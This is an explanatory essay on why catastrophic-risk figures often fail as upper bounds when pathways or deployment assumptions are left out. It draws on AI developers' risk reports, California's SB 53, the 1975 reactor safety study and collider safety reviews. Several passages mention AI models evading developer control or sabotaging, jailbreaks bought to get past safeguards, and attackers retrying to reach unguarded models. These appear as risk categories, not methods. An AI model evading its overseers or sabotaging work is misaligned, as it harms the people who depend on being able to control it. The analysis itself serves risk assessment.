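# How scope and deployment assumptions affect the validity of catastrophic-risk bounds

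## What a risk bound claims and how scope enters it

A catastrophic-risk assessment estimates how likely a technology is to cause harm on a very large scale. Engineers wrote them for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, physicists have written them for particle colliders, and AI companies now write them for their own models. Most end in a number or a short rating, such as "1 in 100,000" or "very low", which readers tend to take as an upper bound on the risk. Whether it is one depends on which routes to harm the analysts examined and how they assumed people would use the technology.

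*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a widely used definition of risk. It describes a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level. A catastrophic-risk figure is one point at the high-damage end of this curve.

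A probability of AI catastrophe means little on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) asks for a defined event, a deployment context, a time period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. The period alone can matter a good deal. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year comes to about 1 in 2,000 over fifty years.

### Estimates and upper bounds

An upper bound on a risk is a claim that the true risk is no greater than a stated figure. An estimate is a best guess that can be too high or too low, but a bound is wrong only if the true risk is higher. A bound of 1 in 10 on a risk of 1 in a million is therefore correct, though not very useful. A bound also takes more argument to support than an estimate, because someone claiming it has to rule out the possibilities that would push the number up, or set the bound high enough to cover them, rather than just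 weigh them.

Ratings in words blur the difference. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the maker of the Claude models rates the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development as "very low". An outside evaluator was not persuaded: in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers wrote that they did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Their objection does not require the risk to be high. A rating can be accurate, by luck or good judgment, and still not be a bound that anyone has established. (The argument for a bound may also contain a mistake, and the figure it produces will not include the chance of that.)

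### Leaving pathways out

Let C be a catastrophe from the technology by any pathway, over an agreed period. Some pathways are in the assessment's scope and the rest are not. Since C has to come about through one group or the other, or both,

P(C) ≤ P(catastrophe by an in-scope pathway) + P(catastrophe by an excluded pathway).

If the probability of the in-scope part is at most b and that of the excluded part is at most r, then P(C) ≤ b + r. Without a value for r, we know only that the excluded part has a probability of at most 1, so b alone puts no limit on the total, however small b is or however careful the analysis. A correct estimate of the in-scope part does give a floor for the total, because leaving pathways out can only make the estimate too low.

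Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about existential outcomes from AI. They divide these into outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that occur without one, for instance through a gradual and permanent loss of human influence over institutions. They note that an analyst who leaves out the second kind has assumed its probability is zero.

Critics of a 1975 reactor safety study complained that the true list of scenarios is infinite but any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, "other", for every scenario not on the list, and giving it its own probability. This is the residual term r above. They pointed out that one piece of evidence about it is always available, because no scenario of this type has happened yet. If one had, it would already be on the list.

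A longer record without a catastrophe gives more reassurance. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant and years are independent, ten years without one are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. A short record alone therefore cannot support a bound of 1 in 100,000.

Kaplan and Garrick's second reply was that the alternatives to reactors also need risk analyses, which will be just as incomplete. That seems right as an answer to someone who would reject reactors only because their risk analysis is incomplete, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the total risk is below some limit. Nuclear analysts now call the uncertainty from what an analysis leaves out "completeness uncertainty".

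If an assessment never mentions a pathway, a reader can infer almost nothing about r from the omission, because the analysts may have considered the pathway and dismissed it or may never have thought of it.

An explicit exclusion is more informative. For example, Anthropic's report covers protections against theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. (Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it.) Anthropic puts several kinds of thief out of scope for these protections: state-sponsored programs that target the company, around ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. The company says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has so far achieved. Because this reason concerns cost and difficulty, the reader learns that r has a component here but not whether that component is small.

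For other pathways, Anthropic does argue that the chance is low. For example, an attacker might buy a secret "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on the black market. Anthropic lists the conditions that would all have to hold for the attacker to succeed and calls the combination unlikely. It also sets radiological and nuclear weapons aside for now because it judges that access to materials limits people more than lack of knowledge does. These judgments are rough estimates of parts of r, without numbers, but an outsider can at least dispute them.

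The most useful treatment is to bound the missing piece separately. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how to do this in its guidance NUREG-1855. If a plant's risk model lacks some item, the operator can carry out a conservative or bounding analysis of just that item. This gives a deliberately pessimistic number for part of r, and with enough of these numbers, one can calculate b + r.

This will not always be possible. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) advises AI developers not to ignore a scenario just because they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if the impact could be catastrophic. For such a scenario, there may be no defensible small r. An honest analyst would then bound only the in-scope risk and state that there is no bound on the total.

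People also leave out scope statements when they quote a risk rating. In a separate report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic limits the scope to threats that arise largely from the model's own actions, and excludes those in which intentional harm by humans plays a central role. The next sentence rates "the overall risk" as "very low but not negligible", where "overall" refers only to sabotage. Anyone who quotes the rating without the sentence before it makes a much larger claim than Anthropic did.

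### Scope set by wording: California's SB 53

A definition can also exclude pathways. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk", so what those summaries cover depends heavily on how the law defines that term.

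The definition is in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to a harm above a set size. The size is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

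- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The term does not cover risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later training by the developer.

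Suppose a criminal gang directs a model, step by step, through an attack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 people. On a plain reading, this falls outside the definition because humans supervised the attack, it involved no listed weapon, and the model did not escape anyone's control. Ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would also fall outside. So would anything done by a model below the computing threshold, although the Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. These choices are defensible in a law, because companies need to know whether it applies to them, but a developer could truthfully report a tiny catastrophic risk in the statutory sense while one of these harms was quite likely.

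Anthropic's report gives "catastrophic risk" a different scope. It uses the phrase in what the company calls its plain meaning, the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. An incident that kills 60 people could meet the statute's threshold but fall far short of Anthropic's. A slow destabilization with no single incident could meet Anthropic's definition but not the statute's. Neither definition contains the other, so a bound under one can't replace a bound under the other.

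A risk bound also depends on its baseline. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose, from absolute risk, which is the level across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If six companies' models all gave the same dangerous help, each company could show that its own marginal risk was close to zero, because the other five would supply the help anyway. All six bounds would be true even though the absolute risk was large. SB 53 uses a different baseline. Its first exclusion subtracts what people can find in libraries and on the open internet, but not what they could get from a rival's model.

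### Fixing the deployment setting

An assessment can cover every pathway and still hold only for one way of using the technology. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man who found a rattlesnake someone had put in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching in was risky, he would have said of course not, and he would have been right about mailboxes in their normal condition.

For an AI model, the normal condition is a set of deployment assumptions. One concerns tools, which are programs the model can operate, such as a web browser or a command line. With tools, a model can act; without them, it can only produce text. Another concerns fine-tuning, which is further training that changes what a finished model can or will do. Anthropic filters the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, but nobody filters the data of a person who holds the weights. A third assumption is that blocking classifiers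 are running. These are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and stop dangerous ones. Assessors also rely on elicitation, the effort they make in a test to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. If they make less effort than later users do, their scores will understate what those users can get the model to do.

Call the assumed setting D. The total probability of catastrophe is then

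P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D).

The vertical bar means "given". An assessment that takes D for granted reports only P(C | D), a conditional estimate.

Some invented numbers show how far this can be from the total. Let the risk be 1 in 100,000 while the safeguards work and 1 in 100 when they do not, and let the chance that they fail be 1%. The first term is 0.99 in 100,000. The second is 1% of 1 in 100, or 10 in 100,000. The total is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the conditional figure. Keeping the two risk levels and varying only the chance of failure gives the following (all figures invented):

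| Chance that D fails | Added by failure, per 100,000 | Total, per 100,000 | Total relative to the conditional figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 1 | 1× |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 11 | 11× |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 101 | 101× |

Failure of D adds less than the main term only if D fails less than about one time in 1,000. This threshold is roughly the ratio of the two risk levels, 1 in 100,000 divided by 1 in 100, so the more a safeguard reduces risk, the more reliable it has to be before an analyst can neglect its failure. If D fails 1% of the time, making the model ten times safer under D and changing nothing else would lower the total only from 11 to about 10.1 in 100,000.

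Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers ask, for each control, what they would do if monitoring showed it was not working as expected. In this report's terms, that question is about P(not D), and a conditional estimate cannot account for the answer.

### Which way the error runs

Because P(D) is 1 minus P(not D), the formula rearranges to

P(C) − P(C | D) = P(not D) × [P(C | not D) − P(C | D)].

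The sign of the bracket gives the direction of the error. The conditional estimate is too low for the total if the technology is more dangerous outside the assumed setting, and too high if it is less dangerous there. Leaving out a pathway, by contrast, can only make the estimate too low.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers remove every safeguard and find a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the public uses the model in that state only 1% of the time, and otherwise the risk is 1 in 100,000. The total risk is about 2 in 100,000, so the testers' figure is fifty times too high. It is a poor estimate but still a valid upper bound, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. An analyst who has found the worst setting can therefore bound the total without knowing how often that setting occurs, though it is hard to show that no worse setting exists.

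Tests often overstate the risk of deployment in some respects and understate it in others. In Anthropic's trial of AI help with planning a biological weapon, participants used a version of Claude without safeguards, which pushes the result above what ordinary customers could get. But they had two days, while Anthropic expects a real project of this kind to take months. A reader who knows only that the safeguards were off can't tell whether the trial as a whole overstated or understated the danger. The NRC wants nuclear analysts to determine whether each source of model uncertainty introduces a conservative bias.

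When people are trying to cause harm, the share of sessions in which D fails is the wrong number to use for P(not D), because attackers can try repeatedly or look for the gaps. If a classifier is down in a random 1% of sessions, an attacker who tries once has a 1% chance of reaching an unguarded model, and one who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of reaching one at least once. An attacker who knows which product lacks the classifier is almost certain to reach one.

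Some events fit either decomposition. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without a classifier, so an analyst may count theft as an excluded pathway, which adds to r, or as one of the ways D fails. Either choice works if the theft is counted exactly once. But theft by the most capable thieves can be left out of both sums if the security analysis puts them out of scope while the misuse analysis assumes that the weights are safe.

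## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and later reactor accidents

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fission products in its fuel go on decaying. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt, and in the 1970s engineers regarded a melted core as the one event that could release enough radioactivity to harm many people outside the plant. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk. His team's work came out three years later as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. (The NRC had taken over the project in January 1975.)

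US commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The team therefore had to estimate how often fuel would melt from records of smaller events, such as pump failures and power cuts.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next. The tree branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails, so four systems produce up to 16 paths. Analysts remove impossible paths, such as those in which electric pumps run without electricity. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, provided that each is conditional on the earlier events in the path.

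To find the probability that a particular system fails, the analyst works backward with a fault tree. Suppose the safety systems lose power if either the alternating or the direct current fails, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of losing power is then about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if both the grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The tree continues downward until it reaches parts with known failure rates.

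Here is one path from the study, for a pressurized-water reactor at the Surry plant in Virginia:

- the plant loses grid power about 0.2 times a year;
- the backup feedwater system, which then has to carry off the heat, fails with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴;
- the grid stays down for more than about an hour with probability 0.2.

The product is 0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about 1 in 170,000.

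The middle number is easy to get wrong. Backup feedwater fails with a probability of only 4 × 10⁻⁵ while the grid is up, and using that figure would make the answer nearly four times too low. Much of the difference arises because two reactors on the site share a diesel generator that can serve only one of them in a blackout. Rasmussen's team found this link, but the method's accuracy depends on how well analysts search for such links.

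### The headline figures

The team identified about 1,000 paths to a core melt and estimated their total probability at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors they expected in the United States by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. They thought the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody, because the molten core would sink into the ground under the plant and the soil would trap much of the radioactivity. They estimated the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year across all 100 reactors, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. They gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the top of the range for core melts was 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

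These comparisons count only early deaths. For an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year, the team also expected 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. But the charts in the executive summary, the part that most people read, used the label "fatalities" and mentioned only in a footnote that these were early deaths. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the summary expressed more certainty than the calculations justified.

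### What the team left out or treated thinly

The largest omission was sabotage. The team found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it, so the headline figures exclude all deliberate human acts. They also judged that a plant would be hard to sabotage badly enough to harm many people. That may be true, but it covers only one part of the calculation, and they gave no number for it.

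The Reactor Safety Study also examined only two plants in detail, Surry and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 98 others. The analysts expected this to overstate the risk because newer plants met stricter rules. But some reactors lacked Peach Bottom's automatic pump shutoff, which cut the calculated chance of a meltdown there after one kind of failed shutdown by a factor of ten. For these reactors, the extrapolation could well have understated the risk.

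For hazards from outside the reactor systems, the quality of the evidence varied a lot. The total to compare these with is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year:

| Hazard | Figure per reactor-year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crash near an airport | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for a damaging crash | Deliberately pessimistic calculation |
| Tornado stronger than the design allows for | Below 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a strike | Weather records |
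| Earthquake | About 10⁻⁷ for a core melt | Compromise between two extreme assumptions |
| Fire | About 10⁻⁵ for a core melt | Analysis of one fire |
| Flood | None | Rule for the largest flood a plant must survive |
| Sabotage | None | No method found |

In March 1975, after the Reactor Safety Study team had published a draft, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent of each other. The team had judged that a large fire was unlikely to cause a large release, partly because design rules kept the cables of different systems apart. After the fire, they estimated the core-melt frequency from fire at 20% of that from all other causes, and decided that their original judgment still held. However, that judgment rested on the deployment assumption that plants are built as specified, and Browns Ferry had broken the cable-separation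 rules.

### The 1978 Lewis review

Heavy criticism of the study led the NRC to set up an outside review group in 1977, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis and including both past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found that fault and event trees were a sound method and recommended using them more widely. They also found that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds, and they would not say whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low.

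Their reason was that they had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them. The team had often picked pessimistic values out of regulatory habit and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which both pushed the estimate up. Failures with a shared cause, and accident sequences that nobody had thought of, could make the true risk higher than the estimate. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to tell. For a reader who wants an upper bound, this uncertainty is not much better than knowing that the figure is too low.

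The group's clearest example of bad statistics concerns three neighboring control rods, which stop the reaction when they slide into the core. One rod fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures cause the other two to fail, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic mean would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", since the lower bound was absurdly low and nothing showed that the truth lay halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. They estimated from operating experience that the chance of a failed emergency shutdown in a boiling-water reactor was four to five times the study's figure.

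The earthquake estimate used the same compromise of treating failures as partly independent, which is risky because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. The team also assumed that two systems had to fail for the core to melt, but forgot to multiply by the number of possible pairs, which is 45 for ten systems. Another group's calculations suggested that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the total.

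The reviewers disagreed about how much the accident sequences missing from the study mattered. Some thought they might add anything from a small increment to a small multiple of the study's figure, but not a factor of ten. Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the total probability of a melt in such a complex machine was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was weak because reactors of the largest type had run for only about 300 reactor-years. Even if the true rate were 1 melt per 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 74% chance of no melt in that time.

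The NRC's summary of the review included the reviewers' complaint that the study's staff had sometimes evaded valid criticism. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, but it kept the study's method. A special committee of NRC-appointed experts later reviewed NUREG-1150, the NRC's update of the study. This partly addressed the complaint that peer review of the original had been inadequate.

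### Three Mile Island

About half the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted on March 28, 1979. The accident began with a fairly ordinary disturbance, the loss of the reactor's normal feedwater. The backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through for the first eight minutes. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, so coolant drained away as it would through a small broken pipe. The operators wrongly concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

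The study's scope included this pathway. Rasmussen's team had listed ordinary disturbances, small leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The group had also noted that maintenance crews could disable safety equipment by mistake.

The event trees represented operators' mistaken beliefs badly. Each system in a tree either works or fails, so it is hard to draw a branch where a system works but operators turn it down because they have misunderstood their instruments. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyze, but they also thought the study had quite likely underestimated how much operators would help. The reactor's design also mattered, because Three Mile Island's steam generators, from a different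 manufacturer than Surry's, held less water and so gave the operators less time.

The study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies about a 1.5% chance of a melt in the first 300 reactor-years. The top of its stated range implies about a 7% chance. One accident is therefore evidence against the estimate but does not refute it. The team was more accurate about consequences. They expected most melts to do little harm to the public, and in this accident the containment building held and the release was small.

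### Fukushima

The March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is harder to classify. A magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and the diesel generators started as designed. Within an hour, a tsunami about 14 meters high, more than twice the height the plant's owner had planned for, flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The cores of three reactors melted over the following days.

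The study covered American plants, so a Japanese plant was formally outside its scope, although the reactors belonged to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom. The study did include flooding in general, and Rasmussen's team named tidal waves as a possible cause of core melts, with a probability they expected to be low. For floods they relied on the design rule, which at one site on the Mississippi meant planning for almost eight times the largest flow on record. That was cautious, but the rule protects a plant only if someone sets the height correctly, and the team had no estimate of how often such a rule would fail.

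The Reactor Safety Study also modeled a loss of all power. In its Surry example, the grid comes back within about an hour in four out of five outages, and about half of the longer outages end within three hours. Fukushima had no outside power for more than a week. Ordinary outages are a poor guide to how long a plant will be without power after a disaster that also wrecks its switchgear.

Three reactors melted together because of a shared cause that an analysis of one reactor could not represent. Suppose three reactors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a year. If the chances are independent, all three melt in the same year once in 8 trillion years on average. If the only danger is a once-in-20,000-years flood that melts all three, each reactor's own figure is unchanged, but the triple melt is 400 million times more likely. Multiplying the single-reactor figure by the number of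 reactors still gives the right average number of melts if that figure includes the flood, but it doesn't show how many reactors could melt at once.

It also misses the effect of one accident on the next. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged equipment that workers were setting up for neighboring reactors, and radiation and debris slowed the work. Such effects raise the probability of a meltdown at each reactor as well as the probability of several meltdowns together. Rasmussen's team had modeled the shared diesel generator at Surry, but not the possibility that an accident at one reactor could cause an accident at another.

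### Predicted and observed melts

By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, one would expect 0.7 core melts in that time. The major accidents give the following rates:

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | About 1 in 4,700 |
| Melted reactors in those accidents | 5 | About 1 in 2,800 |

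The first rate is just inside the study's range, which ended at 1 in 4,000, and the second is outside it.

Counting only light-water reactors, the type used in American plants, barely changes the accident rates. These reactors use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. The restriction excludes Chernobyl, a Soviet graphite reactor that critics of pooling fairly say had little in common with American plants, but it also removes roughly a quarter of the reactor-years. Adding small early reactors whose fuel partly melted makes the record look much worse. A stricter reading of the study's scope would count only US plants, which have had one such accident in well over 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one by now would be about one in five, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. Even that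 comparison stretches the study, whose team thought it should not be extended beyond 100 reactors and about five years. The world record suggests that the estimate was several times too low for reactors in general, though the team made no claim that broad.

Because so few reactor cores have melted, analysts also count near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an NRC study that screened 19,400 reports of events from 1969 to 1979, found 169 accident precursors and judged 52 of them significant. The study estimated the probability that each precursor would lead to core damage. It gave Three Mile Island a probability of 100%, and Browns Ferry had the second highest. This method uses far more data than a count of core melts, but the probabilities still depend on a model of what might have happened next.

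Lewis and colleagues criticized Rasmussen's team for treating a valve failure at Browns Ferry as random. Four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had used up a shared supply of compressed air, but the team assumed the failure could have happened at any time. By the same reasoning, the reviewers wrote, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gas would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

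### Completeness uncertainty and screening

The NRC's guidance NUREG-1855 separates completeness uncertainty, which comes from contributors to risk that are missing from a model, from uncertainty about the model's numbers or form. Analysts leave out some contributors on purpose, for instance because the model covers only a reactor at full power, or because they expect the contribution to be negligible. Others are missing because nobody has thought of them or knows how to model them.

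Analysts can screen known omissions in stages. They first drop hazards that cannot reach the plant, such as an avalanche on a plain. They then make a pessimistic estimate of the risk from each remaining hazard, and can set the hazard aside if even that estimate is too small to affect the decision. In WASH-1400, for example, aircraft crashes would add at most 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or 2% of the total, even if every damaging crash melted the core. Analysts can therefore leave aircraft out of the trees and still include them in the bound.

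Screened hazards still have to be included in the sum, because twenty of them at 10⁻⁶ each come to 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 40% of the WASH-1400 total. Contributors that nobody has thought of can't be estimated this way. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins and several layers of protection, which probably reduce the unknown risk but don't quantify it.

How well plant studies handle the known omissions is still disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized nuclear regulation, objected that later studies assumed no damage from aging and treated reactor vessels as unable to fail. WASH-1400, by contrast, gave vessel rupture a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year. An advisory committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the critique's author had worked from summaries without access to the full risk models, and asked the agency to make those models easier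 for the public to obtain.

### Evidence that reactor studies overstated the danger

Some assumptions in reactor studies made the risk look larger than it was. WASH-740, a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study, assumed that a reactor would lose its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment would then fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-740 found that such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The study was meant to help Congress plan for insurance, so it was appropriate to calculate an upper limit on the damage. But it did not derive the accident's probability from an analysis of the plant. A poll of experts suggested about 1 in a million per reactor-year, and the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

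Some defenders of WASH-1400 think that it, too, was pessimistic. Regulatory staff who reviewed the 1974 draft for what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought it generally too conservative about accident probabilities, but added that it had not addressed all of them. An industry-side report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, went further, concluding that the study's mean result was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty, and found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study's predictions with operating experience published in *Nuclear Technology*, cited a milder industry view that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

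The factor of 12 is hard to reconcile with the accident record. If it applied to core melts, the true rate would be about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a melt within 300 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 800. The report also came from Science Applications, a company that had helped calculate the original trees.

The evidence on releases is stronger. In 2012 the NRC published consequence analyses, called SOARCA, for Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants Rasmussen's team had used. The analysts had better models of how a core melts and how radioactive material settles inside the building. They found slower and smaller releases than an influential 1982 NRC study had assumed, and almost no risk of early deaths. They did not cover accidents at several reactors at once.

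## The safety estimates for particle colliders

Reactor analysts could at least compare their figures with records of pump failures and near misses. No such records exist for a particle collider destroying the Earth, so physicists have had to bound the risk by argument.

A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Two colliders caused public alarm before they started running. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, followed about a decade later and collides mostly protons, at much higher energies.

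People feared that colliders could cause three kinds of disaster. A collision might make a microscopic black hole that slowly swallows the planet. It might shift empty space into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a "strangelet", a small lump of hypothetical matter with many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter until nothing else was left.

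The fear of strangelets grew out of an attempt to calm worries about black holes at RHIC. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed those worries in writing in 1999 and added that strangelets were a speculative but respectable possibility.

Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth colleague then reviewed the dangers for Brookhaven. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, first released in 1999, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, lumps small enough for a collider to make would have to last, the collisions would have to produce them, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely and considered the theoretical case for safety sufficient on its own, but they also looked for evidence that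 depended less on theory.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. If collisions at these energies could set off a disaster, cosmic rays should have done so already. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, though most of these collisions had less energy than RHIC's. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If any collision in our observable past had changed the vacuum, the effects would have reached us by now, so all of those collisions count as evidence. About 10⁴⁷ of them were comparable to RHIC's, which gives a bound on the risk from RHIC of 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

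The argument assumes that natural and artificial collisions are alike in every way that matters, but their products can move at different speeds, which might matter. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so its products move on at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. When two beams collide head-on, the products can be almost at rest. RHIC might therefore make a slow strangelet that survives, even if no cosmic ray has ever left one on the Moon.

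Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this loophole by considering rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which would also produce slow strangelets. These would drift through interstellar gas, become part of new stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per RHIC collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the annual risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

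This repair itself assumes that a strangelet lasts long enough to end up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that one that lasted, say, a millionth of a second would vanish harmlessly in space but might still do damage at RHIC. They also accepted that the Moon gives no useful limit if strangelets form only from gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energies and only at rest. They answered that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics. That seems fair, but it means the bounds depend on theory as well as observation. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined further ways the bounds could fail, but agreed that these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

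Some of the assumptions could later be tested with data from running RHIC, the collider whose safety was in question. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety review for the LHC, reported that RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron, and that the model that described the products of gold collisions also described those of copper collisions. The particles' speeds also supported the assumption behind the Moon argument.

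### How physicists misread their own bounds

Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over that period, so it is consistent with RHIC very probably destroying the Earth. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed this out, and in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) he found a similar mistake in the Brookhaven review. The review's first version described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers dropped the remark and refined the bound to about 1 in 100,000.

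Kent later guessed how the mistake arose. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. If the chance of destruction were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk at RHIC but not a small one.

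Kent also stressed that these figures are bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. Still, the supernova bound over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

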